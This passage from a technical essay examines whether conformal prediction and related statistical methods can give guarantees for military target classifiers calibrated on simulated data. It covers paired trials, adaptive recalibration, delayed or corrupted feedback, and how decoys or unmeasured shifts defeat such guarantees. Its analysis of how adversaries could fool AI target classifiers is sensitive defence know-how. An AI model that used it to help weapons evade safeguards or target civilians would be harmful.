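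*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* uses simulated images without relying on them for the guarantee. The method computes a threshold from the simulated scores but restricts it to the range between two of the ranked live scores. If the threshold falls outside that range, the method uses the nearer of the two live scores instead. The ranks of these two scores depend only on the sizes of the two data sets and the chosen levels, so the tester can compute the worst-case coverage before seeing any data. This worst case holds even if the developer selected or adjusted the simulated data after looking at the live data.

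*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to almost any statistical procedure that controls an error rate. For prediction sets, the method runs conformal prediction three times: on the live data at the target level, on the live data at a slightly looser level, and on the pooled live and simulated data at the target level. It uses the pooled threshold if that falls between the two live thresholds, and otherwise uses the nearer live threshold.

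With 15 live images, a 5% target error and an extra allowance of 2%, the numbers are:

- The live data at 5% error give no finite threshold, so there is no upper limit.
- The live data at 7% error give the largest of the 15 scores, say 0.80.
- The 1,015 pooled scores at 5% error give the 966th smallest, say 0.88.

The final threshold is 0.88, so the set contains every label that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.12. If the simulated images had been much too easy and the pooled threshold had been 0.50, the final threshold would have been 0.80. A new image from the range has a 1 in 16 chance of scoring worse than all 15 live ones, so the error rate could not exceed 6.25%. In general, the error rate stays below the target plus the allowance, however bad the simulated data are. Bashari and colleagues call the allowance an admission cost, because without it the method could gain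 nothing from simulated data.

One test of the method used 30 classes of everyday photographs, with AI-generated images as the synthetic data. The generated Siberian huskies looked convincing, but calibrating on them alone gave only about 60% coverage against a 95% target. In another test, the method selected which parts of a predicted protein structure to withhold, using ten real proteins and 1,000 synthetic ones. For one protein, it withheld everything when using real data alone and 85.6% when using the synthetic data as well. With the synthetic data, bad predictions that it accepted made up about 7% of the protein, above the 5% target but below the 10% limit.

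Like ordinary coverage, the worst-case limit holds only on average over calibration sets, which matters much more with 15 images than with 1,000. If the threshold is the largest of 15 live scores, there is about a 9% chance that coverage on the range is below 85%. In the photograph test, coverage for magpies fell as low as 60% when the threshold came from live images at the looser level. Adding the generated images kept it close to 95%, but only because those images resembled the real ones. When the simulated data are bad, the average guarantee still holds, but coverage can vary as much as it would with a tiny sample.

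A developer with more live data can avoid the extra allowance. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses synthetic labels to learn where a model is likely to make large errors, so that the threshold can be higher for difficult inputs. The method corrects the labels' bias with paired real and synthetic labels, as in prediction-powered inference, and then calibrates on real data not used in the learning. The full target coverage therefore holds however bad the synthetic labels are. If the learned threshold is too low by the same amount everywhere, calibration corrects it exactly, so only errors that differ between inputs matter. On eight regression datasets, the method made coverage more even across inputs and the prediction sets smaller. The method requires splitting the real data, which is hardly possible with 15 images. Its inputs also all come from the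 conditions of use, and only the labels are synthetic.

Civilian engineers have begun to use these safeguards. *Confounding-Valid Conformal Inference for Counterfactual KPIs in Wireless Networks* (2026) uses a small, reliable dataset to limit the effect of a large, possibly misleading one.

### What 30 agreeing pairs leave open

Simulation cannot tighten every bound, and a weapon that rarely fails is the hardest case. Suppose a tester runs 30 pairs of live and simulated trials, recording only pass or fail, and every run passes. In a million other simulated runs, the system fails ten times. These results do not establish that the real failure rate is about 0.001%.

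Every real failure either also happens in the simulator or doesn't, so the real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate at which the system fails live but passes in simulation. The million runs give a precise estimate of the first rate, but only the 30 pairs provide evidence about the second. By the same formula as before, with no disagreements in 30 pairs, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The total is slightly above 9.5%, so adding the million simulated runs gives no tighter a bound than the 30 live runs alone.

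No analysis can improve on this bound without an assumption about the simulator. If the real weapon has a fuse fault that the simulator lacks, and the fault causes 9% of live runs to fail, 30 live runs still have a 5.9% chance of all passing. The simulated runs look exactly as they would without the fault. A method that always reported a bound below 9% after 30 passes would therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time. The same argument rules out any bound below 9.5%.

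The other two methods have the same limit. In the betting method, the stake is capped, so a success can multiply the wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ). After 30 successes, the wealth for a candidate μ can reach 20 only if μ is at least 9.5%, even if the simulators are perfect. For prediction sets, if the threshold is the largest of 30 live scores, the miss rate on the range may still be 9.5% at 95% confidence, and lowering the threshold based on simulation can only raise it.

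Formulas that assume a large sample can hide this limit. If all 30 pairs agree, every difference is zero, and so is the sample variance. The usual normal approximation then gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty, and the reported failure rate is the simulator's own 0.001%. A safety board should therefore ask whether a method's guarantee holds for the actual number of trials. SureSim's does. X4Val, a 2026 method, replaces pairs with a learned predictor, and Chen and Weng note that its guarantee holds only in the large-sample limit.

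A developer could get a tighter failure bound by assuming a limit on the gap, but the 30 pairs don't support any limit below 9.5%. Badithela and colleagues measured savings on systems that often failed or got partial scores, so paired simulation is likely to be most useful early in development, when failures are common, or for graded measures such as miss distance.

### The conditions of the range and the conditions of combat

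Each of these guarantees applies to the conditions from which the live trials came. Chen and Weng define their target as the average over the conditions "encountered during testing". Badithela and colleagues assume that their 120 objects represent kitchen objects in general. Applying a guarantee from a weapon's range trials to combat likewise requires assuming that the trials represent combat, and no number of trials on the range can show how well they do.

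Suppose a guided weapon fails in 1% of engagements without jamming and 25% with it. If 5% of the range trials include jamming, the failure rate on the range is 2.2%. If half of combat engagements include it, the failure rate in combat is 13%. A certificate from the range trials that failures are at most 5% would be true on the range, but a commander who applied it to combat would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than two.

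The tester can correct for jamming if someone foresees it. The 30 live trials can be reweighted to match the combat forecast, but on average only one or two of them include jamming, so the effective sample size falls to about six. It is better to draw the live-trial conditions from the combat forecast, so that about half the trials include jamming. The tester can also assume that the combat distribution is within a total variation distance of, say, 0.05 of the test-range distribution, which raises the bound from 9.5% to 14.5%.

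A smaller problem is that the methods assume each trial is a random draw, but testers usually plan their conditions. The peg-in-hole data, for example, contain six runs of each of eight combinations of speed, search method and side of the apparatus. Strictly, the proof does not cover such a plan, because the conditions of the last runs in each round are predictable, but the effect on the interval is probably small. The average also gives each combination the same weight, even if some are more common in use.

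Live trials remove part of the gap. The real seeker observes real targets through real air, so errors in simulated shadows or heat signatures no longer affect the bound. The mix of conditions still differs between the trials and actual use, and an opponent has a reason to choose decoys unlike those used in testing.

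## Recalibrating during operations

The methods described so far, including those that rely on live trials, set the threshold before the system goes into use. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that keeps adjusting the threshold during use. Once the system learns whether a prediction set contained the truth, the method makes later sets slightly smaller if it did and slightly larger if it didn't. The method guarantees that the share of misses approaches the target over a long run of predictions.

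This guarantee requires no assumption about how the data change. Smoke, decoys and new tactics can appear in any order, and the bound holds even if an opponent picks every case to defeat the system. Nobody has to estimate likelihood ratios or justify a radius. Gibbs and Candès point out that robust conformal prediction must use one cautious threshold because it has no data that reveal the size of the shift. Their method uses observed outcomes, so it can correct for a shift that nobody predicted. The bound also holds if the calibration scores come from a poor simulator.

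### The update rule and its bound

The method replaces the fixed miscoverage level α with a working level α(t), which it updates after each outcome:

> α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t))

Here error(t) is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size that the developer chooses. The system takes its threshold from the sorted calibration scores as usual, but at level α(t).

The vehicle classifier has 1,000 simulated images, a 10% target, γ = 0.05 and a starting level of 0.1. A miss lowers the level by 0.045, and a success raises it by 0.005. The first threshold is the 901st smallest score. After one miss it is the 946th, and after two in a row the 991st. A third miss takes the level to −0.035, which makes the threshold infinite, so the set contains every label. Such a set can't miss, so the level rises by 0.005 each time, and the threshold becomes finite again after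 eight such sets.

This behaviour gives the proof. Below zero the sets cannot miss, so the level rises. Above one the sets are empty and always miss, so it falls. Since no single step is as large as γ, the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After T outcomes, the level equals its starting value plus γ × (αT − number of misses), so the number of misses can never be far from αT. Dividing by T gives the bound:

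> |share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With γ = 0.05 and a starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.95/(0.05T), or 19/T. After 380 outcomes, the share of misses is therefore within five percentage points of the target. After 20 outcomes, the limit is 95 points, so the bound allows any share of misses.

The limit on too many misses is tighter than this. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) bounds too many and too few misses separately, and the miss rate can exceed the target by at most (α(1) + γ)/(γT), or 3/T in the example. The 19 applies only to too few misses, which means larger sets than necessary. So over 20 outcomes, the method does guarantee at most five misses. An opponent who could cause a miss whenever the set left out any label would cause four in those 20, on outcomes 1, 2, 3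 and 12, and then one in every ten.

Smaller steps make the sets steadier but weaken the bound. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005, which gives a bound of 181/T, so the share of misses is guaranteed to be within five percentage points of the target only after 3,620 outcomes. They argue that no better general bound is possible without assumptions about how good the starting level is. They tested the method on daily predictions of stock market volatility with a 90% target. Over two-year windows, its coverage varied no more than chance alone would produce. With a fixed level, coverage strayed far from 90% on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

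A system could satisfy the bound with useless sets, for example by returning all the labels nine times out of ten and an empty set the other time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because coverage holds only on average over the data stream.

### Predicting motion a moment ahead

The method suits a robot that forecasts how nearby objects will move, because the outcome of each forecast is known almost immediately. A planner that updates 20 times a second collects 380 outcomes in 19 seconds. The bound also holds when the robot's own movement changes the behaviour it is predicting, for example when a pedestrian stops because the robot has come close.

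Dixit and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that had to dodge a thrown frisbee. The planner looked ten steps ahead, or half a second. At each step, the system compared the frisbee's measured position with its earlier forecasts, updated a separate level for each number of steps ahead, and drew a region around each new forecast. The planner had to keep the drone outside these regions. The system ran the updates with ten step sizes in parallel, from 0.0008 to 0.13, and favoured those that had recently given the best coverage.

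The table compares the method with two others over 1,000 runs per setting. The bootstrap method estimates forecast error by resampling, and the Kalman filter assumes errors follow a bell curve. All figures are percentages, and the avoidance rates count only runs in which the planner found a feasible path.

| Method | Feasible, 2.5% target | Avoided, 2.5% target | Feasible, 5% target | Avoided, 5% target |
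|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 83.8 | 99.2 | 80.9 | 100 |
| Bootstrap | 87.4 | 100 | 90.3 | 100 |
| Kalman filter | 97.1 | 100 | 97.6 | 100 |

The adaptive method let the drone pass closer to the frisbee. At the 2.5% target, its average closest distance was about half that of the Kalman filter and a fifth that of the bootstrap method. But it found a feasible path less often than either, and the safety theorem assumes that one exists at every step. Dixit and colleagues attribute the failures to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller. The theorem also covers only one-step-ahead forecasts, and only on average over time.

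The guarantee also requires that the system be able to return an unlimited region, which is rarely practical for a moving robot. Dixit and colleagues cap the region at the farthest an obstacle could physically move in one step, which doesn't affect the guarantee if the cap is right. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), whose method ran on a small wheeled robot, clips its regions so that the robot can still find a way through a crowd. According to the paper, clipping voids the nominal guarantee, and coverage can temporarily fall below the 90% target in unfamiliar conditions.

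Changing only the threshold can also make regions larger than necessary. If wind pushes a drone steadily to one side, its errors point that way, but a circular region has to grow in every direction. In *AdaptNC*, Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026) also update the nonconformity score, so the region can change shape. Each change of score makes the old threshold wrong for a while, which they call coverage shock, so the system replays recent observations under the new score and resets the threshold. In three robotic settings, this kept coverage at the target with smaller regions than methods that adjust only the threshold. The long-run guarantee requires the extra assumption that the disturbance from these replays averages out to zero.

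### Outcomes that arrive late, never or wrong

For a weapon's target classifier, the outcomes would come from damage assessment, which may take days and is often inconclusive. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the delay. If each outcome arrives τ steps after the prediction, the method runs τ separate sequences in rotation, and each starts with no feedback. The bound becomes τ times larger, or 19τ/T in the example. With a delay of ten engagements, it takes 3,800 outcomes to guarantee a miss rate within five percentage points of the target. Each of the ten sequences can miss three times before its sets contain every label, so the first 30 engagements could all produce misses.

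A delay does less damage if conditions change slowly. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the errors' memory, meaning the time over which past errors remain informative. In one of their settings, all of which were simulated, each error had a correlation of 0.95 with the next, so the correlation was still 0.60 after ten steps but only 0.13 after 40. The ratio of delay to memory explained performance well in settings of this type, but less well when errors switched between regimes. If an enemy changes decoys every week and damage reports take two weeks, the threshold will always be adjusting to decoys that are no longer in use.

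When some outcomes never arrive, the system can give more weight to those that do. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a rule that divides each update by the probability of seeing that outcome. If the system sees one outcome in five, each outcome it sees moves the threshold five times as far. The long-run guarantee then holds in expectation, provided that the probabilities are known and the system sees each outcome independently of the others. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes another method that keeps long-run coverage when some outcomes are missing.

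Damage assessment probably breaks the conditions of these rules, because the chance of confirming an outcome may depend on the outcome itself. If assessors confirm half of the correct identifications but only a tenth of the misses, since wrong strikes are harder to investigate, then out of 1,000 engagements with 357 misses they would confirm about 36 misses and 321 correct identifications. The miss rate among confirmed outcomes would be 10%, which is the system's target, while the true miss rate would be about 36%.

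Reports can also be false. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, prove a bound for a version of the method that moves the threshold directly. If 50 of 1,000 outcomes are misses falsely reported as successes, and all other reports are correct, the bound grows by 5.5 points. Random errors tend to make the system more cautious because most outcomes are successes, so most errors report a success as a miss. In a test on photographs, this gave coverage above the 90% target and needlessly large sets. An adversary would want to make the system less cautious. One of their remedies discards impossible reports, such as a miss by a set that contained every label, but it cannot detect plausible false reports.

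Other recent work lets an opponent choose the cases and assumes even less feedback. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the system learns the true label only if its prediction set contained it. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), it learns the label only when it declines to predict, and the method limits both how often it misses and how often it declines. For a weapon, declining could mean holding fire while an observer identifies the vehicle. This would give cleaner labels than damage assessment, but each label would take an observer's time and might mean losing the target.

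### Why a target classifier is a poor fit

Even with prompt and truthful reports, a weapon produces too few outcomes for a tight bound. If a force uses a weapon 40 times in a campaign with a target miss rate of 10%, the bound allows seven misses. If the weapon attacks only when every label in the set is a legitimate target, any attack on a civilian vehicle is a miss. The algorithm needs these errors to learn, and later successes bring the average miss rate back to 10% but don't undo the harm.

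The update rule also steers the miss rate toward 10% rather than minimizing it, so after a long run of successes it shrinks the sets until misses occur. With the numbers above, 180 successes in a row would take the level from 0.1 to 1, where the set is empty. A developer can prevent this by capping the level at its starting value. The limit on excess misses still holds, because the cap can only make the sets larger.

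Even with the cap, the weapon could resume attacking after a series of misses with no new evidence about what had gone wrong. The algorithm counts a set with every label as a success, even without a report. After three misses in a row, the weapon would hold fire on the next eight vehicles and could then attack again, even if a new kind of decoy had caused the misses and was still there.

A stricter target makes the recovery slower. With a target of 0.1% and the same step size, a single miss leads to about 1,000 consecutive sets that contain every label. The algorithm is then equivalent to a rule of ceasing fire after the first error, which a commander could follow without any statistics and which does not prevent that error.

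Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, give a method that targets current coverage instead of long-run coverage. It computes the threshold from a window of recent labelled data and chooses the window's length by weighing drift against sampling error. The method needs many labels, in independent batches. If the window is fixed in advance and conditions have not changed within it, their formula puts current coverage, with 95% confidence, within 4.7 points of a 90% target when the window holds 1,000 outcomes, and within 44 points when it holds 50. The formula is probably loose for samples that small, but a weapon would rarely collect even 50 confirmed outcomes before the enemy changed its behaviour.

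### Components that can use it

Adaptive conformal inference remains useful for weapon functions that make many predictions, get the results soon afterward, and can tolerate a miss. Examples are navigation, obstacle avoidance, and predicting where a moving vehicle will be in the next half second. At a 5% miss rate and 20 predictions a second, such a system misses about once a second on average. This is tolerable only because, when it misses, the object is usually only slightly outside the predicted region, and the planner can correct the path 50 milliseconds later.

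A vehicle's model of its own motion is another candidate, since its sensors will detect the effects of wind or damage. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) applies delayed updates to a controller that relearns its vehicle's dynamics while moving, and its safety guarantee again holds over the long run. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses the early period, when there are few outcomes. It gives a robot with a learned model of its surroundings a safety filter that starts with a cautious, precalibrated error limit and adapts as deployment data accumulate. Simulated data could supply such a starting limit for a weapon, but the early predictions would then depend on how realistic the simulator was.

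Operators could also recalibrate a target classifier on reconnaissance flights, if analysts later identify the vehicles it classified. No attack depends on those predictions, and a few days of flights might yield several hundred labels. The bound would then apply to the vehicles that analysts could identify, which may be easier to classify than the ones a weapon encounters.

In tracking, the feedback can be no more reliable than the sensor that provides it. The system checks each forecast against the next measured position, so the bound covers the tracked object's position, not its identity. If the tracker jumps from a tank to a passing civilian truck, the new measurements may still fall inside the predicted regions, and the system would record no misses.

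## Whether anything is guaranteed without data from combat

Sceptics hold that no calculation can turn simulated data into a guarantee about combat. They argue that even if the developer has an excellent simulator and thousands of unlabelled images from the battlefield, every guarantee depends on an assumption that nobody has checked.

### Why an unknown covariate shift rules out useful guarantees

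Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage when the developer knows the likelihood ratio, but in practice the developer often has to estimate it. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) prove in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* that no method can give a useful guarantee at a finite sample size when the ratio is unknown. Their theorem assumes that the developer has labelled calibration data and unlabelled data from the conditions of use, and that there is no conditional shift. If a method guarantees 90% coverage in use whatever the distributions are, its sets must include each possible answer, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. If the answer is an unbounded number, such as a position error, the average length of the sets is infinite.

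Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, prove the same kind of result for guarantees about the one calibration set a developer has. A method that guarantees 90% coverage with 95% confidence must include each possible answer at least 85% of the time. They add that a similar result holds for discrete labels. For the vehicle classifier, a 90% guarantee would require each of the six labels to be in at least 90% of the sets, so the average set would contain at least 5.4 labels. A program could meet the same guarantee with an average of 5.4 labels without using the image, by returning all six labels nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise.

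The proof turns the prediction method into a statistical test:

1. Mark each case by its source, simulator or combat. Without conditional shift, the source says nothing more about the label once the image is known. Statisticians call this conditional independence.
2. Suppose that a method misses at most 10% of labels in combat whenever conditional independence holds. Draw one more case, with its true label. If it comes from combat, reject conditional independence when the method's set misses the label. If it comes from the simulator, reject at random with a probability of 10%.
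3. This is a valid test, because it rejects at most 10% of the time when conditional independence holds.
4. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that when the inputs are continuous, a valid test of conditional independence has no power. It rejects at most 10% of the time even when the hypothesis is false. Roughly, no two images are ever exactly alike, so a tester never sees two labels for the same image, and some fine detail of the images could always explain an apparent link between source and label.
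5. The test rejects exactly 10% of simulated cases, so it can reject at most 10% of combat cases. The method must therefore cover 90% of labels in combat even when there is a conditional shift.
6. Now imagine that every vehicle in combat is civilian, whatever its image looks like. The developer's data would look the same as before, because the combat images have no labels. The method would return the same sets, so at least 90% of them must already contain "civilian vehicle". The same argument applies to every other label.

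The theorems show that a finite-sample guarantee requires further knowledge, not that prediction sets calibrated in simulation will do badly in combat. Qiu and colleagues explain that a known likelihood ratio is enough, because it excludes many of the distributions that the proof relies on.

The theorems also don't apply if a developer assumes that simulation and combat differ only in a short list of conditions. Suppose that the only difference is the share of smoke, and that 120 of 200 reconnaissance images contain smoke. The Clopper-Pearson bound then gives 95% confidence that the share is at most 66%. Calibrating for 66% smoke instead of 60% loosens the failure bound only slightly, and the guarantee holds at this sample size. A sceptic would reply that the developer has replaced an unknown ratio with an unchecked claim that simulated smoke affects the classifier as real smoke does.

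### Decoys that leave no trace in the images

The theorems assume that conditional shift is absent. A sceptic can drop this assumption and make the case with simple arithmetic.

Suppose that 40% of the images met in combat look like tanks, and that the prediction sets miss the true label for 10% of images of every kind. Coverage is 90%. Now suppose instead that a quarter of the apparent tanks are inflatable decoys, good enough to give exactly the same images, and that the sets for these images never include "none of these". The sets miss all of the decoys and 10% of the real tanks, so the miss rate among apparent tanks is 32.5%. Overall it is

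> 0.4 × 32.5% + 0.6 × 10% = 19%

Coverage has fallen to 81%, but the unlabelled images have the same distribution with and without decoys. The share of smoke, the classifier's probabilities and the set sizes are therefore the same too. If the simulated images also have this distribution, a classifier trained to tell simulated images from combat ones can do no better than chance. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so weighted conformal prediction returns the ordinary threshold. A test on the images that gives a false alarm 5% of the time without decoys also gives an alarm 5% of the time with them, however many images it uses.

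The same calculation applies to errors worse than wasting ammunition on decoys. If civilians have bought surplus army trucks, a quarter of the trucks that look military could be civilian. A weapon that attacks when every label in its prediction set is a legitimate target would attack them.

Real decoys are rarely perfect copies, and an extra sensor may expose them. A thermal camera could distinguish a cold rubber tank from a real one with its engine running, which would turn part of the conditional shift into an observable change in the inputs. Yang and colleagues' method assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the source of a case and its score, and they say this assumption can't be tested without an additional condition. Adding sensors makes it more plausible, but the enemy can counter a thermal camera by putting a heater in the decoy.

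### One test record under three radii

Robust conformal prediction allows for both covariate and conditional shift within a chosen radius, so it seems to answer both objections. Sceptics complain that the developer picks the radius, and that this choice matters more than the data.

Take the 3,000 simulated runs without a failure, which support a failure probability p of at most 0.1%. The reduction to two biased coins by Cauchois and colleagues works for failures as well as for coverage. If combat is within a chi-squared divergence D of the simulator, then

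> worst-case failure probability = p + √(D × p(1 − p))

The table compares a perfect simulator (D = 0) with three larger values of D, for the same test record and for a classifier calibrated to 90% coverage in simulation.

| Assumed divergence | Bound on failure probability | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect simulator) | 0.10% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.42% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 77% |
| 2.78 | 5.4% | 40% |

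If a safety board requires a failure probability below 1%, the system passes when the assumed shift from simulation to combat is 0.01 and fails when it is 0.2. The cutoff is about 0.08, and the 3,000 runs provide no evidence of whether the actual shift is above or below it. The developer can also pass at 0.2 by running more simulations. With 30,000 runs without a failure, the bound falls to 0.46%, although the extra runs contain no information about combat.

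Hardly anyone has an intuition for whether a divergence of 0.08 is large. Some definitions of the chi-squared divergence also include a factor of one half, so a board has to ask which definition the developer used. Cauchois and colleagues call choosing the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question in their work.

### What each reply can answer

Statisticians and engineers have several replies, but none of them meets every objection without data from the field.

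| Reply | Unknown covariate shift | Conditional shift | Choice of radius | Field data required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust calibration | Answers it for large samples | No answer | Uses no radius | Unlabelled images |
| Radius from variation in the calibration set | Covered up to the radius | Covered up to the radius | Replaced by another choice | None |
| Radius from earlier systems | Covered up to the radius | Covered up to the radius | Answered if the next system resembles the earlier ones | Labelled data from earlier deployments |
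| Shift tied to an observable parameter | Answered for changes that the parameter tracks | Answered only if the parameter tracks it | Partly answered | The parameter's value and some observed runs |
| Tests during use | Detected quickly | Detected after a delay | Can refute a radius | Images, and confirmed outcomes |

### Calibrating with unlabelled field images

Yang et al. and Qiu et al. respond to their own theorems by giving up the finite-sample guarantee. Their methods are asymptotic, meaning that coverage approaches the target as the amount of data grows. Yang et al.'s method is also doubly robust, because it uses two estimates and needs only one to be right.

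One estimate is the likelihood ratio w(x) for each image x. The other is a prediction m(x), learned from the simulated data, of the probability that the set for image x will miss the true label at a given threshold. The estimated miss rate in combat is

> average of m(x) over field images + average of w(x) × (miss − m(x)) over simulated images

where "miss" is 1 if the set missed the label of that simulated image and 0 otherwise. The first term predicts the miss rate from the field images, and the second uses the simulated labels to correct the prediction. The developer picks the lowest threshold at which the estimate is within the target.

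In the example with 10% smoke in the simulator and 60% in combat, the sets missed 20% of smoky images and 2% of clear ones, so the true miss rate in combat was 12.8%. If the developer's model wrongly predicts a miss rate of 10% on smoky images but the likelihood ratios are right, the first term is 6.8% and the correction adds 6 points, for a total of 12.8%. If the model is right and the ratios are wrong, the correction averages zero and the total is still 12.8%. If both are wrong, with ratios that assume 30% smoke in combat, the estimate is 9.8%. The error of 3 points is the product of the error in the share of smoke, 0.3, and the error in the predicted miss rate on smoky images, 10 points. Using the wrong ratios without the model would have given 7.4%, and using the wrong predictions without the correction would have given 6.8%.

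In one test on artificial data by Yang and colleagues, all the methods reached the target coverage, but weighted conformal prediction gave infinite intervals more than half the time. Qiu and colleagues tested their own methods on real data about HIV risk in South Africa, training on urban and rural communities and predicting for communities on the edges of towns. They chose the threshold with data from 5,136 people in each population. Against a target of 95%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 93.0% of people in the target population and their best method covered 94.1%, with a confidence interval whose upper end was 94.7%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the covariate-shift assumption may not hold exactly in these data. They could measure the shortfall only because they had outcomes for the target population, which a weapon developer would not have.

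An asymptotic guarantee may also need a very large sample to be useful. Qiu and colleagues bound how far the real confidence level can fall below the stated one. If the errors in both estimates shrink with the cube root of the sample size, the bound shrinks only with the twelfth root, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data. The actual shortfall may shrink much faster, but the theory does not guarantee this.

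The basic method fails under conditional shift. Yang and colleagues sketch an extension in which the user states how strongly the label affects the odds that a case comes from the field. This number plays the same role as a radius, and it cannot be estimated from the data. The extension also only reweights labels that the simulator produced, so if every tank-like image in the simulator shows a real tank, no value of the number can account for decoys.

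### Estimating the radius

Cauchois and colleagues propose to estimate the radius from the calibration set itself. They reason that future data may well shift as much as the existing data already vary. The procedure is:

1. Pick a direction in the space of inputs, either at random or by finding the direction in which the nonconformity scores rise fastest.
2. Consider every slab of neighbouring calibration examples along this direction that holds at least a chosen share of the data, such as a third, and find the slab with the worst coverage.
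3. Raise the threshold until even the worst slab reaches the target coverage, for most directions.
4. Convert this threshold into the radius that would have produced it.

The developer still has to choose something, in this case the minimum share of the data that a slab must hold, and the data do not determine it. If a tenth of the simulated images contain smoke, then at most 30% of the images in a slab holding a third of the data can contain smoke. A minimum share of a third therefore protects against about 30% smoke, while a minimum share of a tenth can protect against 100%.

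The procedure also makes less sense for a simulator than for the real datasets on which Cauchois and colleagues tested it. Simulated images vary only as much as the developer programmed them to, so a simulator with little variety produces a small radius. Cauchois and colleagues call the approach well motivated but heuristic. Their success with a fixed radius of 0.01 on shifted regression data is weak evidence that anyone can choose a radius in advance, because 0.01 was roughly the median size of the shifts they had created.

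Earlier systems could provide a better basis. Suppose engineers have measured the gap between simulation and field use for nine earlier target classifiers. If a tenth classifier is exchangeable with those nine, the probability that its gap exceeds all of theirs is at most 1 in 10, by the same ranking argument that conformal prediction uses for scores. Each measurement requires labelled field data, but these come from past operations, and an armed force might have them.

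The weak point is again exchangeability. The two spacecraft studies found very different losses even though they used the same simulator and photographs, so to be exchangeable, the nine gaps would have to come from similar classifiers calibrated in similar ways. An enemy who has studied the first nine systems also has a reason to make the tenth gap larger.

### Tying the shift to something observable

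A single radius has to cover every condition the system might meet. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the radius by assuming that the environment changes with a quantity the system can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. The method trains a diffusion model to produce nonconformity scores for any value of this quantity. The vehicle measures the quantity, generates a fresh calibration set for that value, and computes a threshold. It then adds a margin for the difference between generated and real scores, so the radius has to cover only the generator's errors.

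They tested this in ORCA, a simulator of moving agents, with a vehicle that had to avoid two others in a two-lane corridor. The ten test environments differed in where across the corridor the other agents' goals were. The observable quantity was those agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period. They trained the generator on data from five of these environments, and the other five were new to it. The target was 90% coverage of the agents' paths.

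| Source of the threshold | Result with one plan fixed at the start |
|---|---|
| Calibration data from a single original environment | Frequent safety violations |
| Generated scores, no margin | Some violations |
| Generated scores, margin estimated from test data | Near-perfect safety, 90% coverage reached |
| Generated scores, margin from a theoretical bound | Near-perfect safety, 90% coverage reached |

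When the vehicle replanned at every step, collisions became rarer even where coverage was poor, so a good safety record does not prove that the prediction regions were valid. Generating 500 to 1,000 scores raised the computing time to up to half a second per step, longer than the simulated vehicle's time step of an eighth of a second.

The experiment ran entirely in simulation, and four of the five new environments lay between ones the generator had seen. It therefore shows that the method can interpolate, but not that it can cross from simulation to reality. Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new conditions or, if there are none, from runs in the most similar conditions already observed. The guarantee holds if the true shift is no larger than the estimate, but a few runs cannot establish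 that.

For a weapon, the approach suits weather, terrain and traffic, which sensors can measure. It fails when two different situations produce the same reading, as when measured visibility is the same whether the tanks are real or rubber decoys. Rahaman and colleagues also leave for future work cases where other agents react to the vehicle, as enemies will.

### Testing the assumption during use

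A force could accept an unproven guarantee and watch for signs that it is false. Vovk and his collaborators developed running tests of exchangeability that use imaginary bets. Suppose the claimed miss rate is 10%. The tester starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 1.9 after every miss and by 0.9 after every set that contained the true label, and raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. As in the betting method for live trials, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

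The table gives the approximate average delay before the alarm when the tester has tuned the bets to the true rate. Any other bets would make the average delay longer.

| Change | Data required | Cases before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smoky images rises from 10% to 60% | Unlabelled images | 5 |
| Miss rate rises from 10% to 50% | Confirmed outcomes | 7 |
| Miss rate rises from 10% to 28% | Confirmed outcomes | 27 |
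| Miss rate rises from 10% to 19% (the decoy example) | Confirmed outcomes | 90 |

Smoke triggers the alarm almost at once, because every image contributes to it. The decoys trigger it after about 90 confirmed outcomes, and by then the prediction sets have missed about 17 true labels instead of 9. If assessors confirm one outcome in five, the alarm takes about 450 engagements, so the decoys would probably never trigger it for a weapon that a force uses 40 times in a campaign.

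The theorem of Shah and Peters does not apply to running tests on outcomes, because these tests check only the miss rate and not the whole relation between images and labels. For the same reason, an alarm does not show whether smoke, decoys or a camera fault caused the misses. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence, since a miss rate of 19% is still plausible after 20 outcomes without one.

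### What would settle the dispute

The open question is whether developers can estimate the gap in advance well enough to be useful, since the theorems and the arithmetic of the decoys are not in dispute. A record of predictions could answer this question.

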